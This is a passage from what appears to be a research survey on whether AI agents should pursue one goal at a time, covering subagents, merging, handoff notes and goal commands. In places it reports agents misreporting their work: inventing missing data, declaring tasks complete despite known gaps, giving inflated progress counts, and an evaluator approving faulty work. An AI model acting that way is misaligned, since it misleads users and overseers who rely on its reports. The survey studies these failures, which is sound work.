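|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71% → 35% | 74% → 31% | 93% → 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% → 27% | 53% → 16% | 91% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% → 21% | 92% → 60% | 92% → 66% |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReCAP was about as good as ReAct without delays but 39 points worse with them, which fits the argument well. With the other two models, though, ReCAP did better than ReAct when there were delays, so finishing each subtask first can't have been the only problem. GiG's lead is also hard to attribute to its freedom to switch, because GiG warns the model when it repeats itself and shows it the immediate result of every possible action.

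Examples of earlier successes helped some models a great deal. When Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 such examples from the same kinds of recipe, it completed 86% of attempts with delays and 88% without delays. Delays may therefore do little harm to an agent that already knows a good order of work. Even ReCAP's structure does better with a newer model. In *HaReCAP*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept that structure and added shortcuts for routine actions, and Qwen3.5-27B then completed about 76% of attempts without delays and 50% with them.

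As with the online shop, the effect of a goal limit depends on how much each goal covers. An agent limited to one meal at a time can cut lettuce while the patty cooks, but an agent limited to one ingredient has to wait until the patty is done.

### Delayed answers from tools

The overlapping work in Robotouille belongs to one meal, whereas *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two or three unrelated tasks in one conversation, such as renaming a file and looking up a social media account. Each tool returned its result after a delay, during which the agent could work on another task.

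GPT-4.1 did best of the 19 models, completing every task in 38% of the conversations, and GPT-5 did so in 31%. Much of the difficulty comes from having to succeed at every task in a conversation. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks, and if successes were independent, that rate would produce complete success in about 36% of conversations. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

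Some small models switched tasks often but still scored poorly because they lost track of what each task needed. Weaker models also tended to continue a task without waiting for its result, sometimes inventing the missing information. In the online shop example, an agent with this habit might start the migration without waiting for the user's approval. A limit of one wouldn't prevent that mistake and could encourage it, because the agent would have nothing else to do while it waited. Smaller models sometimes neglected earlier tasks in favour of the latest one, more often with three tasks than with two.

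Agents don't necessarily need special training to use waiting time. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) found that current models can already handle concurrent subtasks and react to new events, though not always as well as models trained for a particular setting. Receiving results partway through other work may still make agents less successful. In *Async-RBench* (2026), nine agents delegated work to subagents and received the results either as each one arrived or all together. All nine did slightly worse when results arrived one by one, with an average success rate of 26.0% instead of 29.7%. In one such run, Qwen3.5 27B ended the job after one subagent reported, while plans it needed were still in another subagent's workspace.

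## One goal per agent, several agents in parallel

When a harness gives each goal its own agent, each agent is limited to one goal, and the system keeps working on the others while one waits for a build or an approval. But the system has to divide the work and combine the results, and either step can fail even when each agent does its part well.

### Several requests in one conversation

Tian, Hu and Du (2026) tested this design in *Context as a Resource* on 150 episodes of coding work, office work or both. Side questions, changed requirements and irrelevant messages arrived during the episodes. All the systems used the same harness and the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One kept everything in a single conversation. Another had a *router*, an agent that reads every message and writes instructions for separate workers. ClonAct, the researchers' own system, replaces the router with a small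 classifier that sends each message, usually word for word, to the context of the task it concerns.

The single conversation succeeded in 66.0% of episodes, the router system in 72.0% and ClonAct in 74.7%. The single conversation did as well as ClonAct on coding alone (74.5% each) but much worse on episodes that combined different kinds of work (54% against 78%).

The gap was widest in 12 episodes that combined a coding job with a request for a read-only report. The single conversation succeeded in 4 of them, the router system in 8 and ClonAct in 11. Tian and colleagues blame restrictions that spread from one task to another. In the case they describe most fully, the router system had been asked to add a feature to Outlines, a Python library, when the user requested a release summary and said not to modify the code. The restriction applied only to the summary, but the system then changed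 no files and the coding job failed. The workers had separate contexts, but the router had both requests in its own context and applied the restriction to both.

Applying each restriction only to the request that contains it would also be unsafe, because every agent has to receive standing constraints, such as the online shop's ban on touching the production database.

A single conversation also makes the user wait. Questions about progress took an average of 28.3 seconds to answer in the single conversation, because they queued behind the agent's current work, compared with 11.9 seconds in the router system and 7.3 in ClonAct. In a separate test with 20 jobs per run, when the interval between requests fell from about 30 seconds to 12, the median wait for jobs rose from 46 to 188 seconds in the single conversation and from 40 to 54 in ClonAct. Even at the faster rate, the single conversation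 completed 90% of jobs within ten minutes of the request, compared with 95% for ClonAct, so separate contexts mostly saved time.

Letting an agent choose whether to do a job itself or start a subagent was riskier. This version completed 96.7% of jobs at the slower rate, as many as ClonAct, but only 66.7% at the faster rate. In one run, the main agent spent over 12 minutes coding without a break, and none of the other 17 jobs got done.

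### Distortion within a context and loss at merging

Separate workers usually edit separate copies of the code, called branches, which the system later merges. Tian and colleagues therefore divide the harm from concurrency into two parts:

total loss = (success alone − success before merging) + (success before merging − success after merging)

"Success alone" is the success rate when an agent does each job undisturbed. The first bracket measures distortion within a context, such as a misplaced restriction, and the second measures errors that arise when the system combines the branches.

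They calculated both parts for ten pairs of features that change the same code. An agent working undisturbed completed both features in nine of the ten pairs.

| System | Alone | Before merging | After merging | Distortion | Merge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversation | 90% | 70% | 70% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Router and separate workers | 90% | 90% | 33.3% | 0 points | 56.7 points |
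| ClonAct | 90% | 86.7% | 63.3% | 3.3 points | 23.3 points |

Isolation removed the distortion, but merging caused far greater losses, so the workers did worse than the single conversation on these pairs. ClonAct's average was also slightly lower than the single conversation's 70%, although the 70% comes from one run and the other two systems had three each.

The single conversation has no merge loss by definition, because the agent edits only one copy of the files. If the agent breaks the earlier feature while adding the later one, the formula counts this as distortion, even if the agent never confused the two requests. The split therefore identifies when a result was lost more reliably than it identifies the cause.

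One pair involved `groupby()`, a function in the template library Jinja2 that sorts items into groups. One worker had to add an option for case-sensitive grouping and the other an option for reverse order. Each changed the function's list of options on its own branch and passed its own tests. When the router system merged the second branch, its list replaced the first worker's, so the case-sensitive option disappeared and the tests for it failed.

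If one agent had finished the first option before starting the second, the function would already have contained the first option when it began the second. Tian and colleagues did not test an agent that completes one feature, clears its context and then builds the other on top. That approach might avoid both kinds of loss.

### Testing the merge first

ClonAct tries each merge in a separate copy before changing the main one. It accepts changes that don't overlap. If two changes conflict, ClonAct shows an agent the other task's purpose and changes, and the agent has to repair the combined code until it passes the tests. If the text merges without a conflict but both tasks changed the same function, ClonAct runs the tests for both. In the Jinja2 case, it had also warned the second worker about the shared function. That worker read the first worker's changes and kept both options.

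Adding only this trial merge to the router system raised its success on the conflicting pairs from 1 of 10 to 8 of 10. That probably overstates the benefit, because the unmodified router system succeeded on 4 and 5 of them in its other two runs. On ten other pairs that did not conflict, success fell from 8 to 6. The rise from 33.3% to 63.3% was measured for ClonAct as a whole, and it could be due to chance because there were only ten distinct pairs (p = 0.156).

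The router system can also lose information when it writes instructions for its workers. On a smaller set of episodes with three different models, the single conversation succeeded 59.6% of the time, ClonAct 63.0% and the router system 51.5%. The router system did worst with GPT-6-Luna, a compact model that sometimes left out details such as a recipient or a date. With that model, the router system succeeded 27.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a single conversation.

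### Splitting one goal between agents

Parallel agents can also share a single goal, as when one writes a program's parser and another writes its documentation. Their work then has to fit together, while the three jobs in the online shop can mostly be done independently. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave 354 coding tasks to three commercial agents, once with subagents available and once without. The main agent decided whether to use subagents and what to use them for. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved without and with subagents.

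| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fix one issue) | 100 | 71 → 71 | 83 → 59 | 77 → 59 |
| RepoZero (rebuild code in another language) | 150 | 60 → 61 | 64 → 40 | 56 → 58 |
| NL2Repo (build a project from a description) | 26 | 9 → 15 | 15 → 17 | 15 → 12 |
| ProgramBench (rebuild a whole program) | 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| LoopsBench (extend a large project) | 28 | 6 → 7 | 2 → 6 | 7 → 7 |
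| All | 354 | 146 → 154 | 164 → 122 | 155 → 136 |

With subagents, overall success rose by 2.3 percentage points for Codex but fell by 11.9 for Claude Code and 5.4 for Kimi Code. Only the two declines are statistically significant. Subagents did the most harm on small repairs and helped somewhat on the largest projects. On LoopsBench, the average share of tests passed rose for all three agents, by 2.9 to 6.0 points. But each agent attempted each task only once per setting, and LoopsBench contributed just 28 tasks.

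Parallel work seldom saved time. The average run took longer with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, and token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high. For Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, the average time rose from 17.5 to 27.8 minutes. In the 366 cases where an agent solved a task both with and without subagents, it was at least 20% faster with them in 46.

In the fast cases, the main agent divided the work well. In one, Kimi Code rebuilt jusText, a library that extracts the main text from web pages. The main agent wrote the central algorithm while eight subagents handled the remaining files and the checks. The main agent collected all eight results before testing, and the run finished in under 8 minutes instead of about 12. Subagents also helped by producing an alternative solution or checking an assumption. When Codex rebuilt the game Halite, it combined its own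 code with parts of a subagent's version and passed 292 of 391 tests. Without subagents, it submitted a program that didn't build.

### How delegated work goes wrong

Li and colleagues also read all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available and found 804 instances of coordination failure in 650 of them. The table lists the most common patterns and two rarer ones.

| Pattern | Share of instances |
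|---|---|
| Agents changed the same or related files at once | 26.5% |
| Too much delegated work left too little time for essential parts | 20.6% |
| Work started, ended or reached the main agent at the wrong time | 20.6% |
| Agents disturbed each other's temporary files or tools | 6.7% |
| Subagents ran in parallel but the essential work stayed sequential | 5.8% |
| Nobody took over after a subagent failed | 5.2% |
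| A subagent did not receive all the requirements | 2.9% |
| The main agent declared the task complete without a full check | 2.2% |

Overwritten files were the most frequent problem. In one run, Codex had written and built its main program when a subagent replaced it with a differently structured version. The main agent noticed and reconciled the two versions, and the result passed the official test, so an instance in this table doesn't always mean that the task failed.

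Other runs ended badly because the main agent misjudged the time. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. At 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Only two had reported back when the time ran out. The submitted program passed 92 of 440 tests, and the main agent never checked which commands were missing. In another run, 17 subagents studied the behaviour of a log viewer but none was assigned to build it, and the result passed no tests.

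Missing requirements and unsupported claims of completion were much rarer. In one example, Kimi Code told a subagent to prepare a package but left out the instruction to update the package's list of public functions. In another, it compared a program's normal output with the original but ignored the error messages, and declared the work complete despite known differences. Such mistakes may be undercounted, because a false claim is harder to spot than an overwritten file. Li and colleagues also did not count the same patterns in runs without subagents, so we can't tell from these counts whether delegation causes the mistakes.

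Stronger isolation would prevent some of these failures. Two of Claude Code's subagents both used the folder `/tmp/t1` for test files, and one replaced the other's files without either noticing. This could not happen to agents on separate machines. Cursor gives each of its cloud agents its own virtual machine, and Anthropic (2026) reports that these agents made more than 30% of the changes merged into Cursor's own code. But separate machines don't help when two agents make incompatible changes to the same function, because the conflict appears only when the changes are merged.

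### Which goals divide well

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) mainly asked whether a team of agents does better than one agent with the same total budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models on each. In some teams, the agents worked independently and the system simply joined their answers. In others, they talked to each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The table shows average success rates, from the worst kind of team to the best.

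| Benchmark | Single agent | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% to 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% to 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% to 34.7% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% to 35.0% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% to 51.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% to 34.6% |

Kim and colleagues report these differences as relative changes, which look larger than the differences in percentage points. The 80.8% gain in financial analysis is a rise of 28 points, and the 70% loss in crafting is a fall of 40 points. The relative change averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and teams, so using a team made almost no difference on average.

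The structure of the tasks explains the extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could study a company's official filings while another followed news about regulation and a third assessed its operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. The messages between them used budget that could have gone towards the task.

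The paper has weaker evidence for its conclusion that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That threshold comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37% of the variation in new data, and one of the two numbers used to calculate the threshold could be zero or negative. The benchmark results don't follow it closely either. One kind of team did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, while coordinated teams did worse on the command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34% of the time.

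The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These factors come from an analysis of the agents' logs and are not failure rates. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, depending on the kind of team. The results for software repair are also imprecise, because each model attempted only 20 tasks per kind of team. The best team's 1.1-point deficit is about two tasks out of 160.

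All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment also gave the team the same total budget as the single agent, so each team member had fewer steps. A company that runs three agents instead of one normally pays for three, and the experiment didn't measure how much that larger budget would have helped. Its main lesson for the online shop is that separate agents suit the three jobs better than they suit the steps of the migration, which have to happen in order.

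### Long runs at Cursor and Anthropic

Two companies have described much longer runs in which each agent worked on one task at a time. Neither run had a comparison group, and both accounts come from people who built the systems. The accounts are more useful for showing where coordination broke down than how much the one-task rule helped.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a system at Cursor in which agents of equal rank first chose their own tasks from a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents could take the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents produced only as much as two or three. Cursor then removed the locks and rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but even with one task each, the agents avoided difficult tasks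 and made small, safe changes instead.

Cursor later addressed this problem by dividing its agents into planners, workers and judges, which separated choosing tasks from doing them. Each worker stays with its assigned task until it is done. In January 2026, Cursor reported that hundreds of these agents had spent nearly a week building a web browser and written more than a million lines of code. The amount of code is weak evidence of its quality. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that the company's chief executive said the browser "kind of works".

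Lin says that workers rarely ran into merge conflicts and could resolve them without help. Cursor had tried a separate agent for quality control and conflicts, but dropped it because it held up the others. Agents can change many parts of a browser independently, whereas Tian and colleagues chose features that overlap. This may be why ClonAct benefited from a trial merge while Cursor's workers didn't need a separate agent.

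Adding agents also adds overhead. In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. Eight isn't necessarily the best team size, because tokens per agent don't measure how much useful work the team completed.

Anthropic used 16 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can execute. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a harness with no planner or coordinator. An agent claims a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version control system rejects the second claim, and that agent must choose another task. When an agent finishes, it merges the others' changes into its own, uploads the result and removes its claim. The harness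 then starts a new session with an empty context.

This worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, the core of an operating system, which was effectively one huge task. Each of the 16 agents still had only one goal, but they now all had the same one. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so the extra agents contributed nothing.

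Carlini solved this by making the task divisible. A new test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the randomly chosen files, and further tests could narrow it down. This let different agents find and fix different bugs. In about 2,000 sessions over two weeks, the team produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile a working version of Linux, at a cost of just under $20,000. Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, a compiler expert who reviewed the code, was generally impressed.

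Some problems remained where tasks interacted. Towards the end, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from uploading such changes. Even after the new compiler could correctly compile each Linux file alongside files compiled by GCC, some pairs of files still failed when it compiled both, so the agents had to look for faults that single-file tests could not reveal.

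## Coding tools that allow one feature or one goal at a time

The agents that wrote the C compiler took one task per session, then started again with an empty context. Anthropic had tried a similar rule with a single coding agent in 2025, then relaxed it as its models improved. Everyday coding tools have adopted looser versions, such as to-do lists that allow one item in progress at a time and commands that set one goal per session.

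### One feature per session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) first describes a failed approach in which a coding agent received a short request, such as to build a clone of claude.ai, and ran in a loop across many context windows. Even Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt the whole app at once and often ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, the agent had to start from half-written, undocumented code, and it spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the basic app working again. Compaction didn't reliably prevent this, because the summaries were not always clear enough.

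The other failure came later in a project, when a new session would see that some features worked and declare the whole job done. A goal limit alone would not prevent that, because the agent also needs to know what remains. The remedy therefore combines a limit with a list:

1. In the first session, an *initializer* agent expands the request into a list of features, with steps for testing each one. The claude.ai clone had more than 200, all initially marked as failing.
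2. The initializer also writes a setup script and a progress file, and saves a first version of the project in Git, a version control system.
3. Each later session begins with a checklist. According to Public Notes, a summary of the method, the agent reads the progress file, the feature list and the Git history, then runs the tests.
4. The agent builds one feature and tests it in a browser, as a user would.
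5. It saves the new version with a description of the change, updates the progress file and leaves the app in working order.

AI Engineer (2026) reports that the feature list is in JSON, a strict data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite it in that format. Marking every feature as failing gives later sessions a definition of "finished" that doesn't depend on how complete the app looks.

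This method is slow. Each session takes 5 to 15 minutes according to *autonomous coding*, a demonstration of the method, so 200 features at one per session would take about 17 to 50 hours. Anthropic credits the method with solving both problems but gives no success rates. The method also combines the one-feature limit with the feature list, the notes, the browser tests and the fresh contexts, so the effect of the limit alone is unknown.

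### From sprints to one long build

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes a harness with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the running app. The first version used Opus 4.5 and kept the earlier rule by having the generator work in *sprints*, building one feature at a time.

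Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. One sprint, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. After each sprint, the evaluator clicked through the app and graded it. If the app scored below the threshold on any measure, the generator had to fix the problem.

This version ran its sprints in one continuous session with compaction, instead of giving each feature a fresh context. The earlier harness had needed context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context filled up. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the resets became "dead weight" with Opus 4.5, which no longer did this.

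The test project was a program for making retro video games. The planner's specification had 16 features, spread over ten sprints. A single agent given the same request produced an editor in which the game didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version was playable, although a wall blocked the way through one level, and it cost more than 20 times as much.

Anthropic's engineer then tried to simplify the harness. A drastic cut made the results worse, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work and could sustain long tasks better than Opus 4.5, so the engineer removed the sprints first. The engineer also moved the evaluator to the end of the build. Building the new test project, a music production program that runs in a browser, took about four hours and cost $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without sprints.

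| Version | Model | One feature at a time | Fresh context for each session | When a separate agent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Never |
| March 2026, first version | Opus 4.5 | Yes | No | After every sprint |
| March 2026, later version | Opus 4.6 | No | No | At the end |

The music program is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could build one large app without the rule. It doesn't show that the rule had stopped helping, because the model, the product, the prompt and the timing of the checks all changed between the two examples. The examples also don't show that sprints helped Opus 4.5, because the single agent that produced the broken game lacked a planner and an evaluator as well as sprints. A fair test would be to build the same product several times with each model, with and without sprints, and report how often each setup produced a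 working product.

Anthropic kept both the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the generator began coding before it had worked out a specification and built a less complete app. The evaluator found that users of the music program couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button captured no sound. The generator had left these features unfinished, a problem that checking each feature before starting the next could catch. But the game maker also had bugs that its evaluator missed, and Anthropic gives no counts for comparing the two programs.

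The generator had only one product to build even without sprints, so the result is about the order of work within a single goal, not about alternating between unrelated jobs like those in the online shop.

### To-do lists with one item in progress

Several coding tools have a rule that the model should work on one to-do list item at a time. *Todo List*, an analysis of the source code of four agent tools, reports that OpenAI's Codex allows at most one item in progress. Anthropic's Claude Code and an agent called Hermes also call for a single current item. Claude Code's rule was part of the instructions for its TodoWrite tool, which also required the model to finish an item fully before marking it as completed.

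This restricts the agent less than it might seem. An item is often just a step, such as running the tests, so a single goal may take up the whole list. Most of these lists also have no separate status for suspended work. If an agent limited to one item in progress stops halfway through the online shop's migration to write documentation, it has to mark the migration as pending, the same status as a job it hasn't started. The list follows the rule even though two jobs are half finished. Claude Code's later task tools record what is blocking an item and who owns it, which makes a suspended job easier to recognise.

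The list can still help the agent keep track of its work. After compaction, Hermes puts only the unfinished items back into the context, so the agent can see what remains and is less likely to repeat finished work. The reminder would provide this benefit even if the tool allowed two items in progress.

Anthropic no longer considers the list necessary for its newer models. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, July 2026) still describes the single-item instruction as a useful way to define the behaviour Anthropic wants. It also reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. By November, according to Anthropic's *todo tracking*, Claude Code offered the list by default only to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models. Newer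 models track multi-step work without it, although developers can switch it back on to display progress.

The advice on notes has lasted longer than the strict limit. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends a special first session, progress notes, Git and a structured file of tests for long projects. It also suggests that a fresh context can work better than compaction, because recent models are good at working out a project's state from its files. However, it describes these models as making steady progress on "a few things at a time".

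### One goal per session

Claude Code and Codex both have a `/goal` command, which keeps the agent working until it meets a condition, such as passing every test after a migration. Claude Code allows only one active goal per session, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a guide to the Codex command, tells users to name one objective and one stopping condition.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
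|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The user | The user, or Codex at the user's request |
| Who decides that the agent has met it | A separate, smaller model | Codex |
| How it pauses | Automatically, after certain errors | When the user enters `/goal pause` |
| How the user removes it | `/goal clear` | `/goal clear` |

In Claude Code, the smaller model normally reads the conversation after each turn and classifies the condition as met, not yet met, or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the agent receives the reason and continues. Otherwise, the goal ends. The "impossible" verdict serves a similar purpose to CORPGEN's rule of giving up after three attempts.

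This check is more independent than asking the agent whether it has finished, but the smaller model can't open files or run commands. It receives only what the agent has put into the conversation, so an unsupported claim there could cause a wrong result. Anthropic advises users to specify how the agent should prove success and what it must not change. Users can include standing constraints there, such as the online shop's ban on touching the production database.

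A new goal in Claude Code replaces the old one. If the user sets a goal for the documentation while the migration is half finished, the command drops the migration goal without queuing it. The half-changed files remain, but the command doesn't bring the agent back to them. A strict limit of one would require the agent to finish the migration first. The command therefore limits how many goals are active at once, but it is up to the user to limit how many jobs are left half finished.

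The two companies also differ on how much a goal should contain. Anthropic suggests working through a backlog of reported issues until none remain, which could put dozens of separate repairs under one goal. OpenAI recommends a goal larger than a single prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog, and advises against a loose list of unrelated work. As with the online shop, limiting an agent to one goal restricts it little if that goal is as broad as a whole backlog.

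Waiting is a problem for these commands too. If a background process is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code postpones the check. It prompts the agent to look for stuck processes after 30 minutes, again an hour later, and every two hours after that. If the agent needs the user's approval and keeps replying without using tools, Claude Code eventually stops the loop but leaves the goal in place. The user can start another session with its own goal in the meantime, which amounts to running one agent per goal.

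Claude Code still allowed only one active goal per session in November 2026. In June, OpenAI's guide advised setting a single objective. Neither company reports whether people who use the command finish more of their work.

### What a new session has to rediscover

Short sessions keep old text out of the context, but the agent has to start each one by working out where the last one stopped. The handoff experiment by KC and Budathoki gives a rough idea of how much work this takes. A second agent took over a partly completed repair, and the table shows the median number of actions and tool results it needed.

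| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and original request only | 99 | 49 | 175 |
| The first agent's full log as well | 41 | 21 | 73 |
| A free-form summary as well | 53 | 33 | 123 |
| Structured notes as well | 55 | 39 | 125 |

The full log saved the most actions, although it made the first prompt much longer (a median of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the summary or notes). Qwen still used half as many tokens in total with the log as with the files alone, because it explored less. With the summary or notes, it used 60% to 63% fewer tokens than with the files alone, not counting the tokens needed to write them.

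The structured notes listed the changed files, the latest test and its result, any remaining doubts, what the next agent might need to undo, and a recommended next step. In a larger experiment with 510 handoffs, KC and Budathoki also varied which model did the first part of the work. The full log reduced the number of actions in all nine combinations of first and second model, and notes produced most of the same reduction.

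Notes also helped the second agent preserve work that was already correct. In 61 of the original 181 handoffs, the first agent had fixed the bug before the interruption, so the second only had to leave the repair intact. Devstral left it intact 77% of the time with just the files and 98% of the time with a summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it completed with the summary. When the repair was unfinished, the summary raised Devstral's success rate only from 13.6% to 16.4%. Gemma did slightly worse on unfinished repairs with either kind of notes than with just the files.

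A harness that builds one feature per session may therefore need good notes even if every session ends cleanly, because each new session works in a codebase with features that earlier sessions completed. Its handoffs should be less disruptive than those in the experiment, where the interruptions came in the middle of a repair. But if a session runs out of context halfway through a feature, the next one has to pick up unfinished work, much as in the experiment.

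Notes can also mislead agents. In one repair of pytest, a testing tool, Qwen succeeded with the log or the summary but failed with the structured notes, which didn't make clear whether the earlier tests had passed. KC and Budathoki also saw agents trust a predecessor's mistaken interpretation instead of checking the code, despite an instruction in the prompt to treat the notes as evidence to verify.

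### A scratchpad that made agents worse

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, found no benefit from a different kind of notes. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. Half of the planned runs used a standard loop of reasoning and acting. In the other half, the agent could also save observations to a scratchpad, which the harness then included in the agent's instructions on every turn.

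On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, no model did better with the scratchpad. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for the parts of the task that the agent completed. With the scratchpad, Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B's fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The average drop across all ten models was about 0.05.

Khanal and colleagues classify six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but the boundary is arbitrary. GLM-4.5 Air, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each lost 0.03, but the first two count as harmed and DeepSeek V3 does not. Only four models lost 0.06 or more. The fact that no model improved is more convincing than the exact number harmed, although the models all attempted the same tasks.

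The proposed explanation is that the scratchpad used up the agent's steps and input tokens. Each run had a cap on steps and a budget of 120,000 input tokens, and saving a note took a step. Sending a 500-token scratchpad on 40 turns, for example, would use 20,000 tokens, a sixth of the budget. In an earlier analysis of shorter tasks, where fewer notes accumulate, two models gained slightly from the scratchpad. This fits the explanation, but Khanal and colleagues did not test it by raising the limits or sending the notes less often.

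These results are compatible with the benefits of notes in the handoff experiment and task records in Switch-SWE. The agents with a scratchpad also received their conversation history at every step, so their notes mostly repeated text they already had. In the handoffs, the notes replaced a history the second agent had never seen. In Switch-SWE, the records accompanied a conversation from which the harness had removed other tasks.

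Writing the handoff notes also used none of the second agent's steps, unlike writing the scratchpad, because another model call wrote them before that agent began. The second agent received the notes in its first prompt, whereas the scratchpad grew during the run. Khanal and colleagues measured how much of each task the agents completed, whereas the most consistent benefit of the handoff notes was saving effort, and their gains in completion were smaller and less certain.

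The most likely explanation is that a record helps when it supplies information the agent lacks and hinders when it duplicates what the agent can already see. A direct test would be to clear the agents' conversation history and then give them the same scratchpad. If the explanation is right, the notes should then improve their scores.

### Splitting a task and checking the parts

Despite the scratchpad result, Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary, much as Anthropic's first harness did. They estimate that this would raise an agent's success rate on very long tasks to its rate on short ones. DeepSeek V3's rate would rise from 79.8% to 92.9%, and Qwen3 30B's from 34.3% to 75.8%.

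They didn't run this experiment, and the estimate is too optimistic because every part has to succeed. The table assumes that the parts are independent and that each succeeds as often as the model's short tasks did. The last column also assumes a perfect check after each part and one independent second attempt if that part fails.

| Model | Whole task, measured | Two parts | Four parts | Four parts, with checks and retries |
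|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.8% | 86.3% | 74.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.3% | 57.5% | 33.0% | 78.6% |

Both models do slightly worse when a task is split into four parts without checks than when they attempt it whole. Nearly all of the potential gain comes from catching a failure before the next part begins. The last column is an upper estimate, since models tend to repeat their mistakes and no check is perfect. In Anthropic's early runs, the evaluator found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway, and its grades became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

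## Drift and early stopping with only one goal

Agents often fail even when they have only one task. In Switch-SWE's uninterrupted sessions, they failed an average of 54% of their tasks, and switching among five tasks raised that rate by 11.5 percentage points. Limiting concurrent goals could at best have prevented those extra failures.

Agents with a single goal fail partly because some tasks are too hard, but they also get stuck, repeat work, stop early or drift. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that did one web task at a time. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of their runs. Dividing each task into explicit subgoals raised Gemini's success rate by about 10 points. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tested 15 leading models on 77 command-line tasks, also attributes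 much of the difficulty to sustaining progress and finishing partial solutions.

### Stopping short of a target number

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PushBench to measure whether agents keep working until they reach a numerical target. In one type of task, the agent has to collect between 10 and 100 items from a software project, such as source files or tests that match a description. Each item is fairly easy to find, so failures reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill.

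A separate program, the verifier, checks each item the agent submits. The agent succeeds only if the verifier accepts at least the target number of different items within a fixed number of steps (180 for a target of 100). Cai and colleagues also measure how runs go wrong:

- *Duplicates* are submissions that repeat an earlier one.
- *Premature stopping* means ending the run, or turning to the user, before reaching the target.
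- *False completion* means claiming to have finished before reaching the target.
- *Reported-count error* shows how far the agent's account of its progress has drifted. It is the difference between the reported and verified counts, divided by the target. An agent that reports 50 items out of 50 but has only 40 valid ones has an error of 0.2.

The study compared three versions of the controller, the part of the harness that carries out the model's requests. The ordinary controller does whatever the model asks. The gated controller won't let the model end the run until the verifier has accepted enough items. The tracking controller has the same gate and also records every submission and search page, removes duplicates, and moves repeated searches on to the next page.

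The table shows success rates on 36 collection tasks. The first three columns cover two agent frameworks, and the last covers two general-purpose memory systems with the ordinary controller.

| Model | Ordinary | Gated | Tracking | Ordinary with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
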